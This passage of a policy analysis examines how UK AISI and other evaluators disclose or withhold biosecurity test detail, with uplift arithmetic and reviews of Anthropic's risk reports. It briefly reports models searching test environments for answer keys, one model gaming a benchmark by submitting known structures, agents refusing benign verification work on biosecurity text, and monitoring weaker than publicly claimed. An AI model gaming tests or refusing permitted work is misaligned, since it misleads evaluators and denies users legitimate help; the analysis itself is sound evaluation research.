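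McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any applicable criterion. That seems too strict, since a missing forecast hardly prevents anyone from checking a score.

### What authors can withhold

McCaslin and colleagues don't want developers to publish hazardous detail. They accept a sample question with parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Their example hides the organism and every laboratory step, but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test.

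A developer can also leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent third party and includes that party's statement about it in the report. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they know that someone without a stake in the product has seen it.

The paper suggests an AI safety or security institute for this role, but an institute can't vouch for its own report. UK AISI could instead ask a foreign counterpart or a non-profit such as METR, which it had already lined up to review its August incident.

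*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers send safety information to governments, to other developers that share their own, and to independent specialists in universities and civil society. The specialists would need relevant expertise, the ability to keep secrets and a habit of looking for weaknesses. UK AISI could let a few virologists and statisticians who met those conditions examine its tests without making the tests public.

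### The criteria applied to UK AISI's protocol results

The protocol-writing results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* are a good test case because the subject is hazardous and the claim is strong. UK AISI reported that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. Comparing this report with one on a single model is slightly unfair, because UK AISI was writing for the public about trends across many models.

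Six of the 28 criteria don't apply. Three concern human markers, two cover tests without a human comparison, and one concerns the time a developer had before release. The grades for the other 22 are unofficial, and another reader might grade a few of them differently.

| Information | What UK AISI published | Grade | Could it safely publish the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and type of attacker | The capability, but no specific threat | Unmet | Yes, in general terms |
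| What a score would show | Below five out of ten, a protocol won't work | Partly met | Yes |
| Sample task and answer | Nothing | Unmet | Yes, with parts blacked out |
| Number of tasks | Three, from a larger set of unstated size | Partly met | Yes |
| Answer format and scoring | Written instructions, scored from one to ten | Met | – |
| Authors of the marking scheme | No qualifications | Unmet | Yes |
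| AI model used for marking | Two grading models, neither named | Unmet | Yes |
| Marking instructions | The scale and the cut-off | Partly met | Yes, with parts blacked out |
| Check on the AI marking | No comparison with human markers | Unmet | Yes |
| Model versions | None | Unmet | Depends on the companies |
| Safeguards switched on | A general remark that they sometimes differed | Unmet | Depends on the companies |
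| Prompts and tools | Nothing specific to these tasks | Unmet | Only some of it |
| Scores | A chart without model names | Partly met | Yes, with labels such as "Model A" |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Standard errors, ten runs per task | Met | – |
| Tests under other conditions | Nothing | Unmet | Yes |
| Human comparison (three criteria) | "PhD-level experts" | Unmet | Yes |
| Conclusions and evidence | A clear claim about capability, less on risk | Partly met | Yes |
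| What would have changed the conclusion | Nothing | Unmet | Yes |
| Forecast | UK AISI said not to read the report as one | Unmet | Yes |
| Uncertainties and disagreements | General limitations | Partly met | Yes |

UK AISI meets two criteria, partly meets six and misses 14:

$$2 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 5 \text{ points out of } 22.$$

That total understates how much UK AISI did. It had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory, which is better evidence than agreement between markers, but it received no credit for this because it missed the minimum on the related criteria. It also linked to a separate page about its method, which may contain some of the missing details.

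The most important omission is the detail behind the human comparison. UK AISI's text and captions don't give the experts' score on the protocol tasks, how many experts there were or what resources they could use. None of these facts would help an attacker, but without them readers can't tell whether the models beat a strong group of specialists or a few people working outside their own fields.

Only the three criteria on elicitation would be hard to meet. UK AISI would need companies' consent to identify the model versions, and perhaps to disclose which safeguards were on. Publishing some prompts could also show people how to get better answers to hazardous questions. If UK AISI met every other criterion, it would score 19 out of 22 without naming a model or describing a procedure.

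UK AISI has published this kind of information before, disclosing in its May 2024 results how long the experts had for each question and how well its AI marker agreed with people. Twenty-two answers for every test would be too much detail for a report for the general public, but they could go in an appendix. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template for this purpose.

STREAM's criteria don't fully cover uplift studies, such as UK AISI's test of non-experts writing protocols, but the paper offers some preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting how researchers recruited participants, what training in AI the participants received, which models they used, and whether the safeguards were on. It also recommends stating clearly what a small study can't show.

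UK AISI reported a 4.7-fold difference in odds, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. But it didn't state how many people took part, which models they used or how they had learned to use them.

### What US draft guidance advises

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, had already drafted advice on what to publish and what to withhold. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is the second draft of a set of voluntary guidelines written mainly for developers.

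It advised developers to publish regular transparency reports with as much detail about their tests "as can be disclosed without introducing risks to public safety". It also advised them to keep a description of each test detailed enough for someone to reproduce it, and to share that description with other developers and partners where appropriate. If the details are sensitive, a developer might show them only to national security authorities.

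An appendix on chemical and biological risks is more specific. The U.S. AI Safety Institute thought it could be useful to publish:

- the general method for constructing threat scenarios
- broad categories of attacker
- the factors used to decide which scenarios matter most
- how the developer chose and organised its expert panels

It advised more caution with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm and information about specific pathogens. Developers might share these only with a limited group.

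For individual tests, the institute suggested disclosing the experts' backgrounds, the time they had, the number of runs and, in uplift studies, how the researchers chose the participants and the sample size. UK AISI left most of these out of its protocol results.

The American draft and STREAM are closer than they might seem. STREAM asks for an overall conclusion about risk, while the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in its draft, was wary of publishing estimates for particular scenarios. A developer could state that a model presents a medium risk without revealing which scenario worried its staff most.

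Neither document binds the institutes, and testers still have no settled practice to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a CAISI draft until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge".

### A more open example from Shanghai

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, was more open in July 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists 18 models by exact version and developer. Thirteen are Chinese, American or French models that anyone can download, and the other five are closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

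The laboratory published each model's scores on named general benchmarks. It also described its risk tests and placed the results in one of three zones. Green means routine use is acceptable, yellow means stronger protections are needed, and red means developers should stop developing or releasing the model. The biology tests covered laboratory troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge, including whether models refused to share it.

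No model reached the red zone in any area. In biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. It gave those subjects about 15 pages and cyber operations 17, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have published much more about cyber than about biology and chemistry.

This openness makes the work easier to challenge. Another laboratory can download the same 13 models and run similar tests without asking a company's permission. A developer can dispute a result because it knows which version of its model the result came from. Readers can also compare a company's older and newer models, or models with and without extra reasoning, which UK AISI's unlabelled charts don't allow.

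But results for named models can help an attacker choose one, particularly when a test covers both what a model knows and how readily it refuses. Shanghai AI Lab also tested models that were already available, so it did not get the advance warning that UK AISI gets when companies share a model before release.

Even with the models named, a reader could reproduce every score and still not know whether a model in the yellow zone would make an attack more likely. The laboratory acknowledged that firmer claims about biology and chemistry would require detailed threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, how, and where AI would help them.

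### The institutes' replies

The institutes' policies and guidance suggest three replies to the demand for more detail. One is that publishing more could break agreements with companies, and losing access to new models would probably do more harm than leaving a name off a chart.

But this explains only a small part of what UK AISI left out. UK AISI doesn't need a company's approval to say how many experts took a test that it wrote itself. Even some people at a leading developer have favoured sharing results beyond government. Kolt and colleagues, a group of ten that included three people at Google DeepMind, proposed giving the results of safety tests to other developers and independent specialists, while sharing commercially sensitive details of training only with governments.

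Another reply is that publishing a test can spoil it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testers can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also supports publishing enough to be checked. It advises testers to read a benchmark's questions where possible before relying on it, and to compare automated marking with human judgements on a representative sample. Outsiders cannot read a private test, but the institute that owns it can publish the results of the marking comparison.

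The third reply is that details that look harmless on their own may be dangerous together. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to consider how someone might combine several pieces of information to cause harm. Suppose a report on watch repair names the fault that defeats most amateurs, mentions elsewhere what poor answers tend to leave out, and ranks the AI systems in a chart. An amateur who puts these together knows which system to ask, what to ask, and how to check the answer.

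This is a good reason to be careful with task names, marking criteria and descriptions of where models fail. An editor who approved the Trends Report's lettered chart and its named virology work separately could easily have missed what the two revealed together. An outside specialist who had seen the whole test could look for such combinations before publication.

The argument could also justify withholding almost anything, because almost any fact might be the one an attacker lacks. An institute that relies on this argument should at least explain what kind of detail it is protecting. The experts' score and the time they had describe the people who took the test, and adding them to the rest of the Trends Report wouldn't bring an attacker any closer to a working protocol.

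## What readers can and cannot work out from the published figures

Some readers will try to interpret UK AISI's results from the published numbers, without the missing details. With a little arithmetic, they can work out more than the institute's wording suggests, but some of the figures are consistent with very different situations.

### 4.7 times the odds

In UK AISI's study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

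Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 people in 100 succeed and 80 fail, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Let $p$ be the success rate with the internet alone and $R$ the odds ratio, here 4.7. The success rate with AI is then

$$q = \frac{Rp}{1 - p + Rp}.$$

Readers need the base rate, $p$, to use this formula. UK AISI did not give it on the web page or in the AISI PDF, and the institute's two 2026 posts on chemistry and biology are about other work. The base rates below are therefore only examples.

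| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with AI | Range implied by the interval | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% | 15 |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 34 |
| 40% | 76% | 65% to 84% | 36 |
| 70% | 92% | 87% to 95% | 22 |

A minister might respond differently to the 5% row and the 40% row. If the base rate is 5%, four in five non-experts still fail with AI, but the AI accounts for about three quarters of the successes. Better safeguards on the models would then remove most of the problem. If the base rate is 40%, many non-experts can already succeed with a search engine, and the minister may want to worry about what is online.

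Readers can also easily misread "4.7 times the odds" as "4.7 times as likely". The two are close when success is rare, as in the 1% row. At a base rate of 40%, however, people with AI are only 1.9 times as likely to succeed. Multiplying any base rate above about 21% by 4.7 would give a probability over 100%.

Even without the base rate, readers can put a ceiling on the gain. For a given odds ratio, the largest possible gain is

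$$\frac{\sqrt{R} - 1}{\sqrt{R} + 1},$$

which is about 37 percentage points for 4.7 and 48 points for 7.9, the top of the interval. So AI probably turned fewer than half of the group from failures into successes, whatever the base rate was.

The interval also contains a clue about the size of the study, because small studies produce wide intervals. UK AISI didn't state the confidence level, but 95% is usual. Suppose also that the two groups were the same size, that each person wrote one protocol and that the analysis was a simple comparison. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is roughly

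$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)} + \frac{1}{n\,q(1-q)}} \approx \frac{\ln(7.9/2.8)}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.26.$$

This gives at least 130 people in each group, and about 390 if the base rate was 5%. The groups may have been smaller if each person wrote several protocols. Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. UK AISI could have printed the group sizes in a few words and saved readers the work of estimating them.

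### A protocol on paper and an experiment in a laboratory

The 4.7-fold result is about writing instructions. A trial by the research group Active Site tested whether novices could carry out the same broad type of work. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on practical tasks, using either AI models or the internet alone. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

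Both results can be right, because someone may produce good instructions and then fail to follow them. The trial also used models from mid-2025, while UK AISI didn't identify the models it tested.

Active Site's trial shows what outsiders can work out with more data. On one task, its researchers recorded that 56 of the 77 people with AI had asked for the right materials, a choice they could make at a computer, but only 12 went on to complete the task. This looks like strong evidence that lack of hands-on experience was the main obstacle.

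Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Others had picked an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had started the practical stage with a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at that stage may have been as high as

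$$\frac{12}{29} \approx 41\%, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{12}{56} \approx 21\%.$$

Bad advice from the models may therefore explain many of the failures that had seemed to come from a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that participants who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might show more uplift.

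Discovering this required the raw records. An odds ratio, or even the success rate of each group, would not have been enough. The raw records contain details of the work that an institute might reasonably show only to trusted specialists.

### 60% and 90% above the experts

UK AISI wrote in its executive summary that models now exceed the expert baseline on open-ended questions by "up to 60%". For help with failed experiments, the summary has "up to 90%" and the main text "almost 90%". These are relative figures, so readers have to multiply them by the experts' scores, which were 38% on the biology questions and 44% on biology troubleshooting:

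$$38\% \times 1.6 \approx 61\%, \qquad 44\% \times 1.9 \approx 84\%.$$

A reader who adds the numbers gets 98% and 134%. The 134% is impossible, which reveals the mistake, but the 98% is believable and would wrongly suggest that the best model was nearly perfect at biology. It missed about 40% of the available score.

The relative figures also make the two results look more alike than they are. On the biology questions as a whole, experts lost 62 points and the best model lost 39. On troubleshooting, experts lost 56 points and the model lost 16, less than a third as many.

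Troubleshooting questions are a subset of the larger set, so if the same model led on both, it must have scored below 61% on the remaining questions. UK AISI didn't give the proportion of troubleshooting questions, but if it were a quarter, the model would have averaged about 53% on the rest. Models seem to be much better at explaining why an experiment went wrong than at answering UK AISI's other questions, and the "up to 60%" figure doesn't show this.

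A relative figure also depends heavily on who the experts were. The same model would have been 41% above the baseline instead of 60% if another group of specialists had scored 43%, and 84% above if they had scored 33%. UK AISI put error bars on the models' scores, but its text doesn't give the number of experts or how much their scores varied.

UK AISI left the experts' score on protocol writing out of its text and captions, but readers can probably estimate it. One chart in the PDF shows the models' protocol scores out of ten, and another shows their performance relative to experts. If both charts use the same scale, subtracting the models' relative performance from their scores gives the experts' score.

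### Safe totals and hazardous breakdowns

None of the numbers missing from these calculations describes a procedure. The base rate is the most sensitive, because a would-be attacker could infer from a high one that a search engine is enough.

Other percentages from the same tests could be hazardous, even though they would look like ordinary results. If UK AISI published the share of failed protocols that lacked each essential component, the table would list those components and show which ones people most often forget. Scores by narrow topic would show an attacker which of a model's answers to trust.

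The "score" level on the scale covers both harmless and hazardous numbers. A total is usually safe to print, but a breakdown may not be, depending on whether it splits the results by type of person, by step or by model. Editors can apply this rule fairly easily because they don't have to judge each figure in isolation.

### "PhD-level experts"

The Trends Report's own wording is dramatic enough for a newspaper headline. UK AISI wrote that models had "far surpassed PhD-level experts on some domain-specific expertise". The report's list of milestones leaves out the qualifier "some" and states that models outperform such experts on open-ended questions, protocols and "lab-based troubleshooting". For the troubleshooting result, the models answered questions about laboratory problems, some of them with photographs, although "lab-based" suggests work in a laboratory.

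The claim that "AI surpasses PhD experts" is accurate as a comparison of test scores, 61% for the AI against 38% for the experts. A reader who sees only the claim will probably imagine something more impressive, and may not realise that the experts also found the test very hard. UK AISI gave the experts' scores and explained that it had designed the questions to be difficult, but only further down. Its warning that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world is in the appendix.

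EconoTimes' article *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) handled this well. It reported the result on biology questions, but also that models still struggled to complete a design task from beginning to end. It included the warning from the appendix and added that the findings don't establish that a model can produce a biological weapon. But it gave no scores, so its readers still couldn't tell how far ahead the models were.

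EconoTimes was covering a 13 October speech by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. McCallum said AI could change the biological weapons threat, though the outcome he feared had not happened. That year MI5 had also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on UK AISI and other agencies. The public has only the test scores, but the centre's staff can presumably compare them with intelligence about real attackers, as the January 2025 International Report advised governments to do.

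### Disagreements about the danger

Few outside readers have written directly about the level of detail in these reports. The STREAM criteria are the main exception, but McCaslin and colleagues wrote them for companies. Most of the published argument is about how dangerous the models are. For example, the post describing "a fundamental shift" between the two editions of the International Report was about capabilities.

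Much of the argument concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. Rodriguez and colleagues report that when Active Site found no significant difference between its groups, some readers took this as confirmation that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. On that view, high scores on written tests overstate the risk. Others replied that the models in the trial weren't good enough yet.

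*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on attackers' lack of experience, and that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The three and their co-authors, scientists at SecureBio, have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Mak also worked on the reanalysis of the trial, so the paper and the reanalysis did not reach the same view independently.

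More published data would settle part of this disagreement. UK AISI's unpublished studies of novices in the laboratory are directly relevant, and their success rates would be safe to print. But to prove the claim about the simplest route in public, Jia and colleagues would have to describe the route and list the skills it needs, and those details should stay out of print. For that claim, readers have to rely on the scientists' experience, or on other specialists who have seen the full argument.

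Another complaint is that nobody has turned the scores into an estimate of risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far biosecurity tests are from such an estimate. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence.

The 4.7-fold result shows how large the gap is. An attacker needs more than a feasible protocol, so the chance of overall success is a product:

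$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{feasible protocol}) \times P(\text{everything else} \mid \text{feasible protocol}).$$

If AI changes only the first factor, it multiplies the overall chance by about four when the base rate is 5%, by 1.9 when it is 40%, and never by more than 4.7. The result is still tiny if the second factor is one in a million, but alarming if it is one in ten. UK AISI published nothing that would let readers estimate the second factor, and estimating how many people would try is a job for the intelligence services.

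Turner also gave a group of AI agents a draft of the review and the papers it cited, and asked them to verify every statistic. This went well until nearly every model he tried began refusing because of the subject, so he checked the draft by rereading it. The safeguards that companies add to stop attackers can also hinder people looking for mistakes in the biosecurity literature.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the British and American institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. UK AISI, by contrast, asked readers not to treat its Trends Report as a forecast. That's reasonable for a summary of test results, but it leaves readers to decide what a rising line on a chart means for the chance of an attack.

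### When reviewers see the private version

Readers can't easily tell whether the evidence an institute withholds is more worrying than the evidence it publishes. But outsiders have been able to compare the two for one AI company. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, and has seen material that the public hasn't.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers worked from the company's internal report and agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than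 the public evidence suggested, so a careful member of the public would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Withholding those examples may have been justified, since describing what monitoring missed could help someone else evade monitoring. But Jurkovic and colleagues could tell readers what the examples suggested without printing them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. METR called the review "relatively lightweight" and made minor changes to it after Anthropic commented.

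Anthropic redacted much more from a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't tell from a blacked-out page whether text was removed for this reason or to prevent weapons or attacks. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

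One number from that episode shows how an accurate sentence can mislead readers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the August report. According to the public version, AI had substantially sped up Anthropic's research, but the speed-up had not reached "a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

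Readers cannot tell from the public statement that the factor is less than two whether it is 1.97 or 1.2. "About two, and possibly more" would have been more useful and no more dangerous, at least as far as weapons are concerned. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

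Outside review can also change the public text. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. The reviewers had seen unpublished material and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of their updated review.

Most readers never get that access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the August report favourably, assuming that Anthropic hadn't left out the worst without saying so. Readers of the Trends Report have to make the same assumption about UK AISI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, while UK AISI covered the subject in two sentences.

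METR's findings show that an outside reviewer can say in plain words whether withheld evidence makes a conclusion stronger or weaker. A reviewer who had seen all of UK AISI's novice studies could write, for example, that "the unpublished results show less uplift than the published ones." Ministers would learn a great deal from that sentence, and it contains no instructions an attacker could use. METR's findings concern monitoring and the speed of research at one company, not biology, and they don't show that UK AISI's unpublished results are worse than its published ones.

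## Whether the withheld detail would help an attacker

UK AISI gives the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding some of its tests, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't explain how the missing detail would help anyone do harm. The argument needs four steps:

1. The detail is not already easy to find.
2. An attacker could use it.
3. The report would bring it to the attacker's attention.
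4. Leaving it out would keep it from the attacker.

Any of these can fail. Suppose an editor gives each step a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that the omission makes a difference is then

$$0.5^4 \approx 6\%.$$

A 6% chance of helping an attacker would easily justify cutting a laboratory instruction that no minister needs and that might contribute to thousands of deaths, but it's a poor reason to cut a figure that ministers need and that could do little damage.

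### Information that is already online

In the 2026 International Report, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the weapons-related information AI systems provide is already accessible on the internet. For much general science, this weakens the argument that withholding it hinders attackers. But they added that AI lets novices find such information, and see how it applies to their situation, faster than internet searches alone. UK AISI's protocol study supports this. Non-experts with AI did better than those with only the internet, which suggests that not everyone can easily use what is online.

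Some researchers have used the first step to decide what to publish. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes a sensitive result about how fragile the safeguards on one biological AI model had become. GovAI published it because other public models already outperformed that one, so the risk of misuse was most likely low. Asking whether an attacker already has something better is a stricter test than asking whether a fact appears somewhere online.

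AI may also make small clues in a report more useful to an attacker. A layperson can now ask a chatbot about a technical term that would once have meant nothing to them. But the chatbot may supply the missing fact without the clue, in which case the report adds nothing. A clue probably helps most when the attacker's model can give the answer but the attacker doesn't know what to ask.

### Who could use the detail

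A trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that some people can do little even with a capable model. Reflection, an AI company, recruited 20 people with no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, already described in published papers, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten people with Beam got zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3.

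The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points, but one person scored 56. The other nine averaged

$$\frac{10 \times 6.6 - 56}{9} \approx 1.1.$$

Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but ten people per group are too few to establish that. When two people in ten score above zero, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A security service also has to worry about the person who scored 56, however low the average is. Nobody tried any of the plans in a laboratory, so the trial can't show whether the best one would have worked.

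Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, but newer models give better advice and are beginning to use specialist software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents at RAND, a research institute, and found that they could begin to operate biological tools. This could lower the expertise an attacker needs, although the researchers recommended further tests of whether agents can produce useful designs.

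Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient. The answer affects what a report should leave out. A novice may not understand a technical detail, while a specialist may already know it. The detail is probably most useful to people in between, such as those with some laboratory training who have never worked in the relevant field, and neither trial recruited such people.

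*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that studies of whether AI increases biological risk were early-stage and often speculative, and argued that a confident answer needs both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. The case for withholding a detail ought to meet the same standard, at least in private. An institute should be able to describe who would use the detail and what that person lacks.

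### Attention

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early statement of the third step. It was written by 21 researchers, including Bengio and staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper warns that test results showing new offensive technologies could spur investment in weapons programmes. It compares this with the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was supposedly that it was possible.

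UK AISI publishes the trend in its test results but withholds the test itself. Withholding the test does little about this hazard, because someone who has never thought of asking a chatbot for help with a weapon can still get the idea from a chart of the rising trend.

News coverage takes the findings to a wider audience. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* named the type of virology work in its second paragraph. It also reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability and overstates how much the models helped, judging by UK AISI's figures. An attacker who relied on the article would overestimate what AI could do.

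The idea that AI might help attackers is already widely known. By October 2026, Jia and colleagues had written that media coverage had revived the debate about AI and biological misuse. Another report stating the general idea therefore draws little extra attention to it, but a report that identifies a particular weakness could still draw a lot of attention to that weakness, because far fewer people know about it.

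### Rebuilding tools from partial descriptions

Withholding a detail protects people only if an attacker can't reconstruct it. UK AISI and SecureBio tested a version of this problem in their October 2026 study of biological AI tools. AISI explained that some developers publish a paper about a tool but keep its code and trained model private, to protect its commercial value or limit misuse. If an AI agent can rebuild the tool from the paper, keeping the code private achieves much less.

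The researchers gave four AI coding agents three tools to rebuild. In half of the attempts the agent got only the abstract of the tool's paper, and in the other half it got the whole paper. Agents had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. Each agent tried every task three times under each condition, for 72 attempts in total. *ReproBAIT* reports the results as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure, so 100% means the copy did as well as the original on that measure.

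| Tool | Average score with abstract | Average score with full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design (closed source, the simplest) | 101% | 100% | $12.73 |
| Protein sequence design | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| Protein structure generation (the most complex) | 7% | 14% | $31.24 |

The last row excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 100% by submitting known structures instead of building the tool. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. A few attempts reached 55% to 60% of the original tool's score, but they produced much less varied structures. The time limit may be partly why agents fell short, since the developers' own training code scored zero under the same conditions.

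The comparison between the abstract and the full paper comes closest to directly measuring how much extra published detail helps someone with an AI agent. For protein sequence design, the full paper raised scores by 7.7 percentage points, and all four agents did better with it. For molecule design, it made no real difference because the agents already matched the original with the abstract alone. Scores for the third tool varied too much to show whether the full paper helped.

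On this evidence, withholding most of the paper would have done little to protect the two simpler tools. The researchers concluded that withholding code "does not by itself assure control" over what a tool can do. According to the abstract of *ReproBAIT* on the institute's website, rebuilding a tool could "invalidate" controls on who may use it. The paper uses the milder word "weaken", which fits the results better.

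There are several reasons not to apply this result directly to safety reports. The agents received the data needed to train each tool, which an attacker might not have, so the researchers suggested more work on controlling data. The agents could also have seen the papers or code during their own training. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on protein sequence design. Each score also covered only one function of a tool, so a copy that matched the original on that function might be worse at other functions.

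The most important difference is that a coding agent can check its work. It builds a version of the tool, scores it on the computer and tries again, many times in one night. Someone filling a gap in a laboratory protocol has to run an experiment to check a guess, which takes time, materials and skill. Leaving out a laboratory step should therefore protect much better than leaving out computer code. An agent can often test a cyber attack on its own computer, so omissions from a report on cyber attacks may protect less than omissions from one on biology.

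*ReproBAIT* also omits the name of the closed-source tool, for commercial reasons, and the publication date of the tool's paper, because the date might have identified the tool. The researchers evidently thought readers could work out a lot from a small clue.

Removing hazardous material from a biological AI model's training data can also fail. Further training might undo the removal, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers got one protein model to reconstruct much of what its developers had removed. This finding is about a model, but a knowledgeable human reader may also be able to fill a gap using the surrounding text.

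### The hazards of publishing a test

Attackers are only one reason to be careful with a test. Shevlane and colleagues' list of hazards, written in 2023 before UK AISI existed, covers several others.

The first hazard is that evaluators may spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development. Besides results, Shevlane and colleagues named three things that evaluators might share too freely. One is the test itself, because someone could train another model on its questions and correct answers to make that model better at the hazardous subject. Another is any technique for getting the best performance out of a model, since it may work on similar models. The third is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous in order to study it.

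The misuse argument for withholding a large question set is stronger than the one for withholding a single question, because hundreds of answered questions could improve a model, while one question about a laboratory problem may teach a human reader almost nothing. The argument also depends on the subject, since answered questions on photosynthesis would only make a model better at photosynthesis.

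Competition is the second hazard. If a developer learns from a rival's test results that it is falling behind, it may rush its next model and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers could tell each other when a model passes a high threshold, and share more only once it is released. An institute could follow the same policy to limit this competition, even if it had no concern about weapons.

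The third hazard is that developers may train models to pass the test. A developer might do this deliberately, to pass an outside audit, or by accident, if the questions appear online and end up in the training data. The researchers recommended keeping some tests private and limiting their overlap with the training data.

Finally, a test can endanger outsiders while it runs, as UK AISI's cyber exercise did in July 2026, but withholding the results wouldn't have prevented that.

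### Test leakage

A test leaks when a model learns its questions or answers in training. The questions don't have to be hazardous for this to matter. Suppose a model has memorised a share $m$ of the answers and would get a share $a$ of the other questions right. Its score is

$$s = m + (1 - m)a.$$

A model that would score 40% on new questions scores 58% if it has memorised 30% of the test. If the expert baseline is 48%, the leak makes a model that is worse than the experts appear better.

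Memorised answers cause false alarms on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the requests in a test of safeguards leak, a developer can train a model to refuse those exact requests, and the model may still answer similar ones. The score is then falsely reassuring, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

Leakage is a good reason to withhold even harmless questions, but not from everyone. Preventing misuse means keeping a detail from attackers, while preventing leakage means keeping the questions from developers and off the public web, where developers collect training data. An institute could show harmless questions to a group of university biologists with little risk of misuse or leakage, on condition that they didn't post them. Sharing a whole test with the company whose model it measures may ruin the test, even if the risk of misuse is small.

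Models can also look for the answers during a test. In Reflection's biology tests, Beam and several other models searched their test environments for files that might contain the marking scheme or expected answers, but found nothing useful. Because models may search this way, testers should keep the answers out of the environment as well as off the web.

### WMDP, a public test without the most sensitive questions

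In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to publish a test of dangerous knowledge without revealing that knowledge. The first version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) had 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cyber security and 412 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. The researchers made it public because companies and governments kept their own tests private, which made it hard for others to study how to reduce the danger.

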